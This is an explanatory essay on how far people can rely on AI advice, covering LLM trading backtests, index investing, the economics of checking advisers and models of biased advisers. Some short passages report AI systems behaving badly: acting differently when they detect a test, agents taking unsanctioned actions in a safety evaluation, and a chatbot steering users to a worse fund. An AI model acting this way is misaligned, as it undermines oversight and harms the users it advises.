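The models' good results in 2022 came from holding a lot of cash. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, and the average alpha was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. In the typical run, market and style exposures accounted for 78% of the return. Wang also replaced the stock in each trade with a random one from the same sector on the same day. On average, the models' decisions ranked at the 54th percentile of these random versions, and decisions made with no skill would rank at the 50th.

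The models' timing was poor as well. At the market's peak in February 2020, they had 69% of their money in stocks on average. They had 14% in stocks at the bottom in March and only 42% by the end of June, after most of the recovery. The five models that traded regularly tended to buy stocks with good news, but the news did not predict the following week's returns. When Wang removed the headlines from the prompts of two models, their returns hardly changed.

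The trend-following rule did very well, but an investor would have had to choose it in advance. It was one of five textbook rules compared, and another lost 6.5% in 2026. The 2020 figures are also too high for any strategy that held these 56 stocks, because Wang chose companies that are large today.

Wang tested small and mid-sized models. *From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave a similar task to ten models that included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The models traded stocks in the CSI300, an index of 300 large Chinese companies, from January 2024 to April 2026, using only anonymized prices and trading volumes. Five of the ten beat the index, which rose 36.9%. The paper then split each model's return into a market part, a style part and a part due to its choice of stocks. The table shows the results for four of the models, in percentage points averaged over repeated runs.

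| Model | Market | Style | Stock selection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +41.8 | +29.2 | −0.7 | +70.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +35.0 | +16.6 | +0.2 | +51.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | +40.0 | +11.8 | −14.9 | +36.9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +32.1 | +22.0 | −77.8 | −23.7 |

Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model whose stock selection didn't lose money, and its gain of 0.2 points over more than two years is practically zero. Qwen3.6-Plus earned the most because it leaned towards investment styles that did well in those years. An investor could have bought the same styles without a language model, although it's hard to know beforehand which ones will do well.

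Zhu and colleagues trained 18 statistical predictors on prices from 2008 to 2022. Six of the eight listed in the main results also beat the index in this test, and the best gained 86.6%. As a group, the predictors favored large companies whose prices had risen steadily, so this investment style may explain much of their success too.

These models were trading under a researcher's rules. *AI Managed Household Portfolios* (Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan, 2026) instead collected stock recommendations of the kind a household might ask for, recording them each day so that no model could know what would happen next. The portfolios were poorly diversified, leaned towards large companies with rising prices, and mostly followed media attention. *Chatbots Chase Headlines When Picking Stocks, Research Finds* (ThinkAdvisor, 2026) reports that one version of ChatGPT recommended about 20 holdings and kept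 18% to 20% of the money in Nvidia throughout.

Carlin and colleagues compared each stock with others of similar size, price relative to book value, and recent performance. Neither the portfolios that the models left alone nor the ones they actively managed earned significantly more than this benchmark. A saver who followed the advice would have made a large bet on one company without a measurably higher return.

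### Leaked answers and luck

Most claims that an AI system beats the market come from a *backtest*, which replays past prices and records what the system would have earned. A backtest is worthless if information from the future gets into it, and this happens easily.

Timing errors alone can create a false profit in a backtest. Suppose a company announces good results at 16:05, after the New York market closes at 16:00. Many backtests match news to prices by date, so they let the system buy at the 16:00 price, before the news is published. Wang tested a simple rule on 2026 data: buy a company's stock after a headline says that it beat expectations or raised its forecast, and bet against the stock after the opposite. The rule earned 0.32% per trade when news was matched by date, but lost 0.07% when it could act only after publication.

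A language model may also have memorized what happened in the period it is tested on. Wang gave GPT-5.6 Luna no data and asked how individual stocks had moved in 20-day periods of 2022. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. Its guesses were much less accurate for periods after its training data ended.

Zhu and colleagues found a similar effect in one model's explanations of its trades. With company codes visible, the model described a stock as a "defensive blue-chip", although the only other data it had were prices and volumes. When the researchers replaced the codes with aliases and kept the numbers the same, the model made no trades in any of the 25 trials. Hiding names seems to work well as a remedy. None of ten language models tested on the masked data identified both the company and the approximate date more than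 1.5% of the time, even with five guesses at the company.

Another problem is choosing what to test. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026, first released in 2025) reports a long backtest and reexamines two published trading systems, FinMem and FinAgent, whose developers had tested them for about six months on five or six well-known stocks. FinMem's developers reported a 62% gain on Tesla. When Li and colleagues reran the system over the same six months, it gained 20% with one OpenAI model and 5% with another.

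They then extended the test to two decades and more than 100 stocks, including companies that later failed or left the market. For stocks chosen at random, buying and holding returned 6.7% a year, FinAgent 4.5% and FinMem −0.1%. Both systems used models from the GPT-4o generation, which are now old. But the test covered years that were in the models' training data, which should have helped, and both systems still returned less than buying and holding.

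Live trading avoids leaks, but each day happens only once, so luck is hard to rule out. In Wang's study, two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart, so a ranking based on one run of each would have depended largely on luck.

The same noise makes real skill hard to detect. With one year of daily returns, Wang's estimates of alpha had a typical standard error of 7.2 percentage points, so a run would need an alpha of about 14% to be statistically significant. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of years, a true alpha of 2% a year, which would be very valuable, would take about 52 years to confirm. A single run without significant alpha is therefore weak evidence that skill is absent, and the average over all 91 runs is stronger evidence.

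Picking the top performer from a long list also makes it easy to mistake luck for skill. If 1,000 managers each have an even chance of beating the market in any year, about 31 of them will do it five years in a row. The same is true of 1,000 AI trading systems, and their developers will probably advertise only the successful ones.

### Where AI has found gains

Some results do favor AI, but language models played no part in one of the most striking. *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a trading system with two language-model analysts, tested with simulated money at real prices. The system ran on its fixed backup rules for the whole test, buying about ten stocks that had recently risen the most. Between March 11 and August 28, 2026, its account gained 34.5%, while an S&P 500 fund gained 14.4%. However, the account's return was lower than the fund's relative to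 its risk, and at its worst the account was 26.8% below its previous peak, compared with 6.3% for the fund.

The researchers also replayed the period with the language models switched on. Versions with and without them all gained between 55% and 59%, which suggests the models added little. Although the people who knew the system best built the simulation, the original replay still beat the actual account by a wide margin, 25.8 percentage points over the dates both covered, partly because some real orders never went through.

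Stronger evidence comes from a Stanford team led by Ed deHaan, which reported in 2025 that a trained statistical model could have improved on the portfolios of 93% of US mutual fund managers between 1990 and 2020. The model, which the team called an AI analyst, adjusted each fund's holdings every quarter using only public information. The result is impressive, but nobody in 1990 had the methods or computing power to build the model. DeHaan has said that much of the advantage would disappear if every investor used such a tool.

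*Generative AI and Asset Management* reports that hedge funds relying on generative AI outperformed others, and attributes the gains to the funds' own AI specialists and to ChatGPT's strength in analyzing information about particular companies. This fits Grossman and Stiglitz's argument about costly information. It is also compatible with Sharpe's arithmetic, because some active investors can beat the market as long as others trail it.

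A saver with a chatbot doesn't have those funds' specialists, and the professionals she trades against have the same models or better ones. Even if she invests in a hedge fund that has a real advantage, its fees may take most of the gain, as in Berk and Green's example. Neither trading benchmark included the strongest models of late 2026, which may well pick stocks better. To profit from that, however, she would need a better model than other traders use, which is much harder to get than one that picks stocks better than she does.

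### What other decisions lack

Few other decisions favor ignoring experts as strongly as investing does. Beating the market is zero-sum, because one investor's gain above the average is another's loss. Medical advice is not zero-sum. If an AI system finds a tumor that a doctor missed, no other patient becomes sicker, and if every hospital adopts the system, patients can all be better off. Sharpe's arithmetic is therefore no reason to expect the average medical adviser to be worthless.

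Competition also makes good investment advice less useful. Once enough traders know that a certain kind of share is cheap, they buy it until it no longer is. A rule for spotting heart attacks, by contrast, keeps working however many hospitals use it. A principal can ask whether advice would still be useful if everyone followed it. Advice to wear a seat belt would be, unlike a tip about an uncrowded beach. Many decisions fall somewhere in between. For example, an AI assistant that polishes a job application may help the applicant only until her rivals use it too, but teaching her to do the job better is valuable even if they also learn.

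The index investor also gets a great deal of expertise for free. Share prices are public and combine the judgments of thousands of professionals who lose money when they are wrong. She can ignore every adviser and still pay a price that reflects much of what these professionals know, as long as enough of them keep checking prices. A patient choosing between two operations has no public price that combines doctors' judgments. If he ignores his doctor, he has to rely on his own guess or whatever rule he has. Where there is no such price, a good treatment guideline or an official weather forecast can partly serve the same purpose, because experts have already put their knowledge into it.

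Even within personal finance, the argument for ignoring advice applies to only some decisions. A saver who pays off an expensive credit card, finds a tax-free account or starts saving earlier does not gain at other traders' expense, so a merely competent adviser can help her with all of these.

A clinic or a school can judge its advisers the way researchers judge fund managers, by including those who failed and dropped out and checking whether a good record came from skill or from favorable conditions. But it cannot assume that its experts will do as badly as fund managers.

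### An assistant that recommends the index fund

GPT-5.2 steered Choukhmane's simulated savers towards diversified funds. *Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026) studied what real investors did after they started using an AI assistant.

Her data come from a US wealth-management platform that introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024. They link investors' questions and the assistant's answers to those investors' later trades. It was unclear in advance whether the assistant would spread sound advice, make researching single companies so easy that people picked more stocks, or just agree with whatever they already planned to do.

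Baldinger found that adopting the assistant increased investment in index funds relative to individual stocks by 7.6 percentage points. Investors began using the assistant at different times, so she could compare changes in their portfolios around those dates, a design called staggered difference-in-differences. For example, if adopters' share of index funds rises by 10 points while that of comparable investors who have not adopted rises by 2, the estimated effect is 8 points.

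To measure whether this helped, she estimated each investor's *return loss*, the expected return given up by being poorly diversified at a given level of risk. Return loss fell by 0.43 percentage points on average, and by 1.01 points for the least diversified portfolios. On $100,000, that is an expected gain of $430 a year for the average adopter and about $1,000 for those who started out least diversified. The average gain is more than half the difference in fees between the two funds in the 30-year example.

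Baldinger's supervisor, the finance professor Arpit Gupta, writes in *Your Portfolio on AI* (2026) that his profession has tried for decades to get the public into index funds, with little success, and that talking to a chatbot finally works. The result should carry weight because it rests on actual trades, not on what people say they would do. But these investors had chosen to join a wealth-management platform, and some may have turned to the assistant because they were already planning to diversify. Comparing investors who used the assistant with those who didn't cannot fully rule out that explanation.

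The contrast with the Nvidia-heavy portfolios probably comes largely from the questions asked. Carlin and colleagues asked for stocks, while Baldinger's investors asked about retirement, taxes, risk and their existing holdings as well as particular companies. Choukhmane and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 recommended different amounts of stock to men and women, whereas a written default would give both the same answer. About two-thirds of the difference arose because men and women wrote different questions, and the rest appeared when the questions were identical except for the stated gender.

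An assistant can also steer people away from a good default. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) found that a chatbot promoting the worse of two index funds cut the share of people who chose the better one by almost 30 percentage points.

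## Finding out whether anyone checks the adviser

An index investor depends on other investors' research to keep share prices sensible. Relying on checks that other people pay for is *free-riding*. Someone who follows an AI system's advice because she assumes somebody has tested it is also free-riding, but it is harder for her than for the investor to find out whether anyone is doing the checking.

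### Why some investors must keep paying for research

In their 1980 paper, Grossman and Stiglitz, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, imagine traders who choose between a safe asset and a risky one, such as a share. The share's payoff has two parts:

$$u=\theta+\varepsilon$$

Any trader can pay a cost c to learn θ, which might be the state of the company's order book. Nobody can learn ε, which is luck. Informed traders, who have paid, buy when θ is high. This pushes the price up, so traders who paid nothing can learn something about θ from the price.

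They cannot learn everything, because the supply of shares also varies at random. When the price jumps, an uninformed trader can't tell whether others have discovered good news or fewer shares are for sale. Without this noise, the price would reveal θ exactly, and each informed trader could save c by reading the price instead. But if they all stopped paying, the price would contain no information and someone would gain by paying for it again, so the market would have no equilibrium.

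With noise, the number of informed traders can settle. Each new one makes the price more revealing and shrinks the advantage of the rest, until paying for research and reading the price leave a trader equally well off. Grossman and Stiglitz calculate this point for normally distributed payoffs and traders with constant risk aversion a, who dislike a gamble of a given size equally however rich they are. If some traders pay and others don't, then

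$$e^{ac}=\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u\mid \text{price})}{\mathrm{Var}(u\mid\theta)}}$$

The top of the fraction is the variance left after reading the price, and the bottom is the variance left after doing the research. Suppose ac = 0.1. Squaring both sides gives a ratio of $e^{0.2}$, or 1.22, so the price must leave about 22% more variance than the research does. If the price left less, some informed traders would stop paying for the research.

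Suppose the payoff has a variance of 200, half from θ and half from luck. Research reduces the variance to 100, and reading the price reduces it to 122, so an investor who only reads the price gets 78% of the reduction without paying for research. If research cost half as much, the share this investor misses would fall from 22% to about 11%. AI tools that make research cheaper could therefore make the prices that index investors pay more informative.

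Prices can be good even when few traders do research. In the model, as research becomes more precise, prices approach perfection while the share of traders who pay for it falls towards zero. Extra noise hides more of what the informed traders know, but it also makes research more profitable, so more traders become informed. The two effects cancel exactly, leaving prices as informative as before.

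### What the growth of index funds does to prices

According to *AI Herding, Retail Investors, and New Sources of Alpha* (Alsahli, 2026), index funds' share of the money in US funds grew from 34% in 2016 to 55% by the end of 2025. Passive investors hold about a third of the US stock market. If markets corrected themselves as well as they do in the model, the growth of index funds would leave prices as informative as before.

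Haddad, Huebner and Loualiche (2025), in *How Competitive Is the Stock Market?*, used institutions' holdings to estimate how much of the correction happens. When those around them trade less aggressively, investors trade more aggressively, but this makes up for only two-thirds of the change. The conventional view is that if one person stops looking for $20 bills on the floor, someone else will take over. *Passive investing is reshaping the stock market*, from the Swedish House of Finance, borrows that image from the three economists. They found that limited information, market power and restrictive contracts hold investors back.

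As a result, the rise of passive investing over 20 years made demand for individual stocks 11% less responsive to price. A large sale that would once have lowered a stock's price by 10% would now lower it by about 11%.

Coles, Heath and Ringgenberg (2022), in *On Index Investing*, disagree that prices have become less informative. They studied companies that moved between two indexes, the Russell 1000 for the largest US companies and the Russell 2000 for the next 2,000. A company that drops into the Russell 2000 goes from one of the smallest in its index to one of the largest, so index funds hold more of it. Index funds' ownership rose by about 2% of the company's value, and active funds' ownership fell by a similar amount.

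People then did less research on the company. Views of its official filings fell by 14.1%, analyst reports by 10.8% and Google searches by 3.8%. But the economists found no change in how well its share price reflected information, including how quickly it adjusted to earnings news. According to the full paper, the tests could have detected fairly small effects, between a sixth and a third of a standard deviation.

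The two findings can both be true. A price may move more when somebody sells a large holding and still reflect, on average, what investors know about the company. The index study covers small shifts in ownership between 2007 and 2016. In Coles and colleagues' model, the result holds for a shift of any size, but their data cannot show what would happen if index funds owned nearly everything. Lamont (2026), in *Don't Blame Indexing for Your Problems*, argues that the passive share matters much less than whether enough other investors remain, with the right incentives and the freedom to trade on their views. He sees no level of passive ownership below 100% that would obviously break the market.

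An index investor can therefore keep free-riding for now. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, describes one way this could change. Outsiders can learn from a price only if they roughly understand how other traders' knowledge gets into it. If AI systems that nobody can interpret did most of the trading, prices would be harder to read and free-riding on them would be less attractive. He presents this as an adverse scenario to prepare for, and thinks AI's benefits for finance probably outweigh its risks.

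### When a check is worth its cost

A user of AI advice can also do her own checking. Let d be the share of errors that a check catches, with p still the chance that the advice is right and L the loss if it is wrong. If she would otherwise follow the advice, a check that costs k is worth making when

$$(1-p)\,d\,L>k$$

Let L be the saver's possible loss of $8,000. If a check catches half of all errors, its benefit falls from $400 to $40 as p rises from 0.9 to 0.99. An hour with a human adviser for $100 would be worth paying for in the first case but not in the second.

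This assumes the check never rejects good advice. The last column of the table shows the result if it rejects 2% of good recommendations, each of which would have gained the saver $2,000.

| Chance the advice is right | Benefit of a check | Benefit after wrong rejections |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $400 | $364 |
| 95% | $200 | $162 |
| 98% | $80 | $41 |
| 99% | $40 | Less than $1 |

Even a free check is nearly worthless when the adviser is right 99% of the time. Checking such a good adviser makes sense only if the checker is also very good or the possible loss is much larger.

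It can be reasonable to check a better adviser less, but the final decisions may get worse. Suppose a check costs $100. At p = 0.97, its benefit is $120, so the saver checks. The check catches half of the errors, and the rest cost her $120 on average. At p = 0.98, the benefit is only $80, so she stops checking, and errors cost her $160 on average. She is still $60 better off overall because she saves the $100. If one person pays for the checks and another bears the losses, as with a doctor and a patient, the second person is $40 worse off with the better adviser.

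*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested how Claude models handled this trade-off when checking drafts written by another Claude model. Nine lookups covered every line of a draft, and this full check took 27 minutes. When 5% of drafts contained an error, skipping the check lost an expected 30 minutes, so the break-even error rate was 4.5%. The reviewers switched from not checking to checking at a stated error rate between 2% and 5%, close to the break-even rate. In 96% of reviews, they made either all nine lookups or none.

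Checking can therefore disappear suddenly as an adviser improves, at least among AI reviewers. How much they check also depends on the adviser's reputation. In one test, 30% of the drafts had errors but the experimenters told the reviewers that only 3% did, which cut lookups by 7.2 on average. The reviewers missed errors because they didn't look up the relevant lines. In all 20 reviews where they looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, they corrected the figure.

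The reviewers may have been wrong to stop checking entirely. A single lookup caught 32% of errors. If a lookup takes about three minutes, one is worth making even at an error rate of 2%, since it saves an average of 0.02 × 0.32 × 600 minutes, or nearly four minutes. A saver who has no time to check a whole financial plan can still look up the fee on the fund it recommends.

### How better advice crowds out checking

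Advice can also lead users to search less for information themselves. In Chen and colleagues' example of a correct AI warning about severe illness, the doctor stopped ordering tests and patients were worse off. In a second example from their September 2026 paper, advice draws attention to the wrong place. A hospital sorts patients into three serious categories, where a correct decision is worth 30, and a routine one, where it is worth 5. Without AI, staff focus on telling the serious categories apart. An AI system then reports, for four patients in five, that the routine category is more likely than staff had thought. Staff start to look for routine cases as well, and the average value of their decisions falls slightly, from 4.59 to 4.57.

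In the model, whenever some advice does harm like this, there is also a way to make advice steadily more informative that first worsens decisions and then improves them. Advice in the middle of that range is good enough to stop people looking but too weak to replace what they would have found. Chen and colleagues recommend that organizations record follow-up tests, searches and reviews as well as final decisions. A hospital could compare how many tests its doctors order before and after it introduces an AI system.

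People may also follow advice to avoid blame. In *Working with AI*, Lagziel and Tsodikovich (2024) study a decision-maker who wants to be right but also cares whether the AI system is wrong. Suppose a doctor's own diagnosis is right 80% of the time, and 60% of her patients are healthy. A correct diagnosis is worth 1 to her, a mistake the AI system also makes is worth −1, and a mistake she makes by overruling it is worth −3.

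When the system is right a little less than 75% of the time, she diagnoses the disease only if both she and the system find it. Just below 75%, this makes her right in 81% of cases. Lagziel and Tsodikovich call 75% the *dependency threshold*. At that point, if the system finds the disease and she does not, the chance that she is right is two-thirds. Overruling the system gives her an average payoff of 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 3 = −1/3, and following it gives her the same, 1/3 × 1 − 2/3 × 1 = −1/3. If the system improves any further, she follows it every time, and her accuracy drops from 81% to 75%. Her accuracy doesn't return to 81% until the system itself is right 81% of the time.

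The drop disappears if she loses the same amount for a mistake whether or not the system made the same mistake. An employer that wants staff to check an AI system should therefore not punish them more for wrongly overruling it than for wrongly following it.

A field experiment with recruiters found a similar drop. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 resumes and gave some of them AI recommendations of randomly varied quality. Recruiters with the better AI assessed the applications less accurately than those with the worse one, who spent more time on each resume and were less likely to choose the recommended candidate automatically. The random assignment makes this good evidence that the AI's quality affected effort. But a recruiter may have less to add to an excellent recommendation than to a mediocre one.

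Catching mistakes also gets harder as they become rarer. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare faults. It also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which keeping supervisors vigilant costs more as an AI system becomes more accurate. In the checking formula, d falls as p rises. People's checking skills can also fade. MIT News links to coverage of a study by MIT researchers in which people who relied on AI to verify facts became 15% worse at detecting fake news.

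People don't always trust AI by default, however. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed programmers who review code and found that 52.6% would trust a human author's reasoning about complicated code, while only 15.0% would trust AI code because it had passed its tests. They said they would use different checks for AI code, but not more checks. These are self-reports, so the recruiters' behavior is better evidence of what people do under a heavy workload.

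### Where the comparison with prices fails

No market rewards people for checking AI advice the way the stock market rewards traders for checking share prices. A trader who finds an underpriced share can buy it and profit from everyone else's mistake, but a user who finds an error in an assistant's advice saves only her own money. Suppose a thorough test of the assistant's mortgage advice would cost $100,000 and save each of its million users $1. The test would save ten times what it cost, but no single user would pay for it.

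Checking an AI system also lacks the self-correction found in markets. When traders stop doing research, prices become less accurate and research becomes more profitable, which brings some traders back. A user gains no more from checking an AI system just because other people have stopped. Checking does become more valuable if the system gets worse because nobody is catching its errors, but only a user who notices the decline will act on it.

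AI advice is also personal. Every buyer of a share faces the same price, so one trader's research improves it for all of them. But two people who ask an assistant about their pensions get different answers, and correcting one person's answer doesn't help the other. Even thorough testing on retirement savings may not have covered a case like a divorced nurse with two small pensions.

Relying on the same model also changes how people's errors combine. If 10,000 investors each misjudge a stock's value by about 10%, in random and independent directions, their average is off by only about 0.1%. If they all use the same model's estimate and it is wrong by 10%, their average is also wrong by 10%.

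*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) found signs of this in the US stock market. The study compares each of 21 unexpected ChatGPT outages during trading hours in 2023 and 2024 with the same times of day on the previous five trading days, for the same stocks.

During ChatGPT outages, small investors' trading volume fell by 5.6%, which suggests some of them were using it to decide what to trade. Stocks also moved together less. The strongest common pattern in five-minute returns explained 11.4% of their variation across the market, compared with 17.0% at the matched times. Market-wide volatility was 27.5% lower, and the gap between buying and selling prices was 2.5% narrower.

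When ChatGPT was available, heavy selling by small investors predicted a further fall in prices over the next few minutes and then a reversal over the following days, which looks more like a shared overreaction. If investors had moved together because ChatGPT helped them all spot the same good information, their trades should have predicted lasting price changes. The reversal is the weaker part of the evidence, because the difference between outages and normal periods was only marginally significant at most horizons.

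Unexpected outages are a good natural experiment, since investors do not choose when they happen. But there were only 21 of them, and the study has no record of what anyone asked ChatGPT or of individual investors' trades. It also covers only stocks that small investors trade heavily. Some users probably switched to another chatbot during the outages, so the true effect of AI advice could be larger.

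Alsahli argues that professional investors can profit when chatbot users all make the same mistake, which would push prices back towards their proper level. In medicine or law, nobody makes money by betting against patients or clients who all received the same bad advice. But the developer of a shared model who learns of an error may be able to correct it for every user at once.

### Who might be checking

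Few people personally verify what a doctor or an engineer tells them. Brunnermeier argues that trusting experts is justified as long as someone can evaluate their performance, detect serious failures and impose consequences. His example is aspirin, which went on sale in 1899. Scientists didn't explain how it works until 1971, but in the meantime doctors could observe its effects and institutions could test it. An AI system is harder to judge this way because it changes between versions and may behave differently when it detects a test.

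Several groups could do this work for AI advice.

| Possible checker | What the checker can find | What the principal can look for |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Whether a company follows its own safety procedures | A published report, and who chose and paid the auditor |
| Independent evaluator | How often a particular version fails on particular tasks | Results for that version on questions like hers |
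| Court or regulator | Harm to people who complain | Rulings against the provider, and terms that limit its liability |
| Rival company | Weaknesses that might win over customers | Comparisons that an outsider can repeat |
| Proof checker | Any invalid step in a formal proof | The checked file and the exact statement it proves |

When an AI company announces that it has hired an outside auditor, a principal can treat the announcement as a promise of checking until the auditor publishes something. Even a good audit may not answer her question, because an auditor can confirm that a company has a sound process for releasing new models without examining whether its assistant gives good advice about pensions.

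Independent evaluators observe AI behavior directly. Brunnermeier describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which reported in August 2026 that AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs. The testers had disabled the developers' cyber safeguards, so the rate does not apply to ordinary use. A saver would learn more from an evaluator that scored an AI adviser's answers to several hundred realistic savings questions.

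Courts act only after something has gone wrong, but they can give companies a financial reason to check their AI advisers. Lagziel and Tsodikovich mention a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information from its chatbot. The airline had argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A company that must pay for bad advice includes its customers' losses in its own L, which may justify a check that no single customer would pay for.

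Expert reviewers have limited time, and AI is adding to their work. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) cites estimates that researchers who adopt language models produce 24% to 89% more manuscripts, depending on the field. The paper's model also shows why editors may struggle to decide which ones deserve a close look. Good writing and extensive analysis were signs of quality when they took more effort, but AI lets weaker researchers produce them too. Similarly, a principal can mistake a long, well-organized answer for one that somebody has checked.

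AI can reduce the work experts do to check solutions. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie and Ye, 2026) describes a system that filters out invalid solutions to research problems before experts see them, while limiting how many valid ones it rejects. With extra training, it reduced human review effort by 57%. It also found errors in published papers, which their authors confirmed, and helped resolve three open conjectures in the Langlands program, a major area of mathematics.

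But a second AI system is a less independent check than it appears. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged human and AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21.0% of the points they raised, compared with 3.1% for pairs of human reviewers. If two models are each wrong on 10% of questions and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of questions. If they share half their errors, both are wrong on at least 5%. No human reviewer raised about a quarter of the points that the AI reviewers did, so an AI system may be most useful as a second opinion for a human reviewer.

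Machine-checked proof comes closest to solving the problem. A proof checker is a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules, so d is close to 1 and k is close to zero. Users don't have to trust the AI system that wrote the proof or know how it found the proof, but they do have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means. Brunnermeier also cites the mathematician Terence Tao's concern that AI is better at producing and verifying proofs than at explaining them, so a result can be certain before anyone understands it.

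Most advice has no formal proof, but parts of it may be just as easy to check. Confirming the fee on an index fund that an assistant recommends takes a minute, even though finding the cheapest suitable fund among hundreds takes work. A principal can make such checks possible by asking for the figures, dates and sources on which the recommendation depends. She can't check a forecast that shares will do well next year in this way, however many sources the assistant lists.

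### Testing the checks themselves

A principal who finds a checker still needs to know how good the checks are. She can ask when the checker last found a serious error and what happened next. If a reviewer has approved the last 1,000 recommendations, the adviser may be excellent, or the reviewer may have stopped reading them.

An organization can tell these explanations apart by planting errors. Suppose a bank slips 20 faulty recommendations into the thousands its staff review each month, and the staff catch 12. The bank's estimate of d is then 60%. If they catch only two, the estimate is 10%, and the bank is paying for reviews that catch few errors. Planted errors may also help reviewers stay alert by making faults less rare. The bank must remove any planted errors that reviewers miss before customers see them.

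It should also send a random sample of recommendations for full review, including those that look fine. If the reviewers find no errors in 30, the true error rate could still be as high as about 10%. They would need to check about 300 without finding an error to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1%. An individual saver will never see that many recommendations, so she has to rely on someone else's records to judge a claim of 99% accuracy.

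If she finds no such records for her kind of question, she should not raise her estimate of p just because millions of people use the assistant. They may all be assuming that somebody else has checked it.

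## Advisers that persuade or have interests of their own

An adviser can pass every test of knowledge and still give bad advice, because it may gain from misleading the principal. Few advisers share the principal's aims closely enough to be trusted completely, so she needs to know how large a conflict of interest she can tolerate before the default policy becomes the better choice.

### When advice conveys nothing

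*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies an adviser who knows something the principal doesn't and can tell her anything at no cost. Economists call this cheap talk. *The Economics of Advice* (Ottaviani, 2000) applies the model to financial advisers.

Let x be the share of her savings that a saver ought to hold in stocks. The adviser knows x exactly, while she knows only that it lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. If she holds a share a, her loss and the adviser's are

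$$L_{saver}=(a-x)^2,\qquad L_{adviser}=\big(a-(x+b)\big)^2$$

The adviser is biased toward her holding b more in stocks than is best for her, perhaps because it earns a commission on them. She knows the size of this bias.

Suppose b is 0.1. If she believed every figure, the adviser would report 0.6 whenever the right share was 0.5. She would learn to subtract 0.1, the adviser would start adding 0.2, and exact figures would soon mean nothing. Vaguer messages can survive. Suppose the adviser says only "low" or "high", with the line between them at t. She responds to "low" with the middle of the lower range, t/2, and to "high" with the middle of the upper one, (1 + t)/2. When x is exactly on the line, the adviser must have no preference between the two messages, so the share it wants has to be halfway between her two responses:

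$$t+b=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{t}{2}+\frac{1+t}{2}\right)\quad\Rightarrow\quad t=\frac{1}{2}-2b$$

When b is 0.1, the line is at 0.3, and she holds 15% in stocks after "low" and 65% after "high". As the bias grows, the line moves down, reaching 0 when b is 1/4. At that level of bias or higher, the adviser would say "high" whatever it knew, so she learns nothing from its advice. Her best choice is then the average of all the values x might take, which is 0.5, so she should follow a default policy of holding half her savings in stocks.

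Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, give the general result. The adviser can use n different messages only if b is below 1/(2n(n − 1)), which is 1/4 for two messages, 1/12 for three and 1/24 for four. Her average loss is then

$$\frac{1}{12n^2}+\frac{b^2(n^2-1)}{3}$$

With the default, it is 1/12, or about 0.083.

### When it is better to let a biased adviser decide

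The saver could also defer completely. The adviser would then always choose x + b, so she would be wrong by b and lose b². (The model allows shares above 1, as if she borrowed to invest.) Deferring therefore beats the default if the adviser's bias, b, is smaller than the default's typical error (the square root of its average squared error), which is $1/(2\sqrt{3})$, or about 29 percentage points.

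She can do better still by letting the adviser choose any share up to 1 − b, which reduces her average loss to b² − (4/3)b³ for any b up to 1/2. The table compares her average losses.

| Bias b | Listen, then judge | Defer | Defer up to a limit | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.083 |
| 0.10 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.083 |
| 0.20 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.083 |
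| 0.27 | 0.083 | 0.073 | 0.047 | 0.083 |
| 0.35 | 0.083 | 0.123 | 0.065 | 0.083 |
| 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

When b is 0.27, the adviser's advice is useless to her, but she still does better by letting it decide than by using the default. This is because the adviser withholds what it knows if it expects her to second-guess it, but uses all of its information when it makes the decision itself. The result is consistent with Good's theorem because the advice depends on how she will use it.

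Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, shows more generally that a principal does better to delegate a decision to an agent than to ask the agent for advice, unless their conflict of interest is large compared with her own uncertainty. Keeping a veto over the agent's decisions usually makes her worse off, except when the conflict is extreme.

These results assume that she knows the bias and can stick to her decision to defer. Neither is easy with an AI system. The bias can also change with the circumstances. In Jain and Roy's main example, a regional manager who wants a larger division advises headquarters on how much capacity to build. The manager can credibly distinguish five levels of local readiness after a forecast of weak demand, but none after a forecast of strong demand, when she has the most to gain from expansion.

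Many clients take advice literally. In Ottaviani's version of the model, some clients do this and the adviser cannot tell which ones. If half of all clients are literal and the adviser's bias b is 0.1, the adviser exaggerates by 0.2. Sophisticated clients subtract 0.2 and learn the truth, while literal ones lose 0.04 on average, four times as much as they would if everyone took the advice literally. An AI assistant with a hidden bias could have a similar effect, but a user could only correct for it if she knew both the bias and how many other users took the advice literally.

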